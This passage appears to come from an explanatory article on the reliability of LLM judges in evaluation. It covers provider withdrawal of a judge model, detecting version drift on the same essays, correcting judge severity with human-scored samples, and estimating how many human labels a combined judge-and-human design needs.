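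A provider can also withdraw a judge. Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points in the study, but all 12 requests to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, failed because its provider had restricted access to the model. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers would avoid withdrawal and unannounced updates.

Changes in an AI judge are easy to detect. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, though detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. This is far fewer items than with people, because the same two versions score every essay and there is no variation between labellers to average out.

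Correcting the judge still requires human scores. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, the false decline of 133 points almost disappeared on average. But the typical gap between a judge's score and the human score on an essay fell only from 191 points to 160, because the judges also differed from people in ways that varied by essay. Having the same model rate an item repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model on one benchmark carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

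The audit examined essay scores. If the judge chose between two answers instead, a change in severity would cancel out because it would affect both equally. Claude Sonnet's correlation with the human scores barely changed when its average score fell by 133 points, which suggests that severity was a large part of the change. But the size of the shift varied between essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the judge. Some essays would therefore have changed rank, and some choices between pairs would have changed too.

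Even a fixed judge can favour some kinds of answers over others. If new labellers agree with it less often than the old labellers did, they may be careless, or they may prefer shorter answers than the judge favours. A judge trained on the old labellers' labels is particularly unsuitable for comparing the two groups, because it has learned the old group's preferences.

Using the judge alongside human labels is safer. The judge labels every pair, people label a random sample from each period, and the analyst uses the sample to correct the judge's average error in that period. A new version of the judge then changes the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it, as long as one version labels all the pairs in a period. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) explains how to calculate the number of human reviews this kind of design needs. If the judge's labels account for 30% of the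 variation in people's choices, and the judge labels far more pairs than people do, the example needs about 1,070 independent human labels instead of 1,530.

The reduction in labels depends on a pilot study to measure how well the judge predicts people's labels. If the pilot suggests a 30% reduction but the true figure is 10%, 1,070 labels give only about a 70% chance of detecting the five-point shift.
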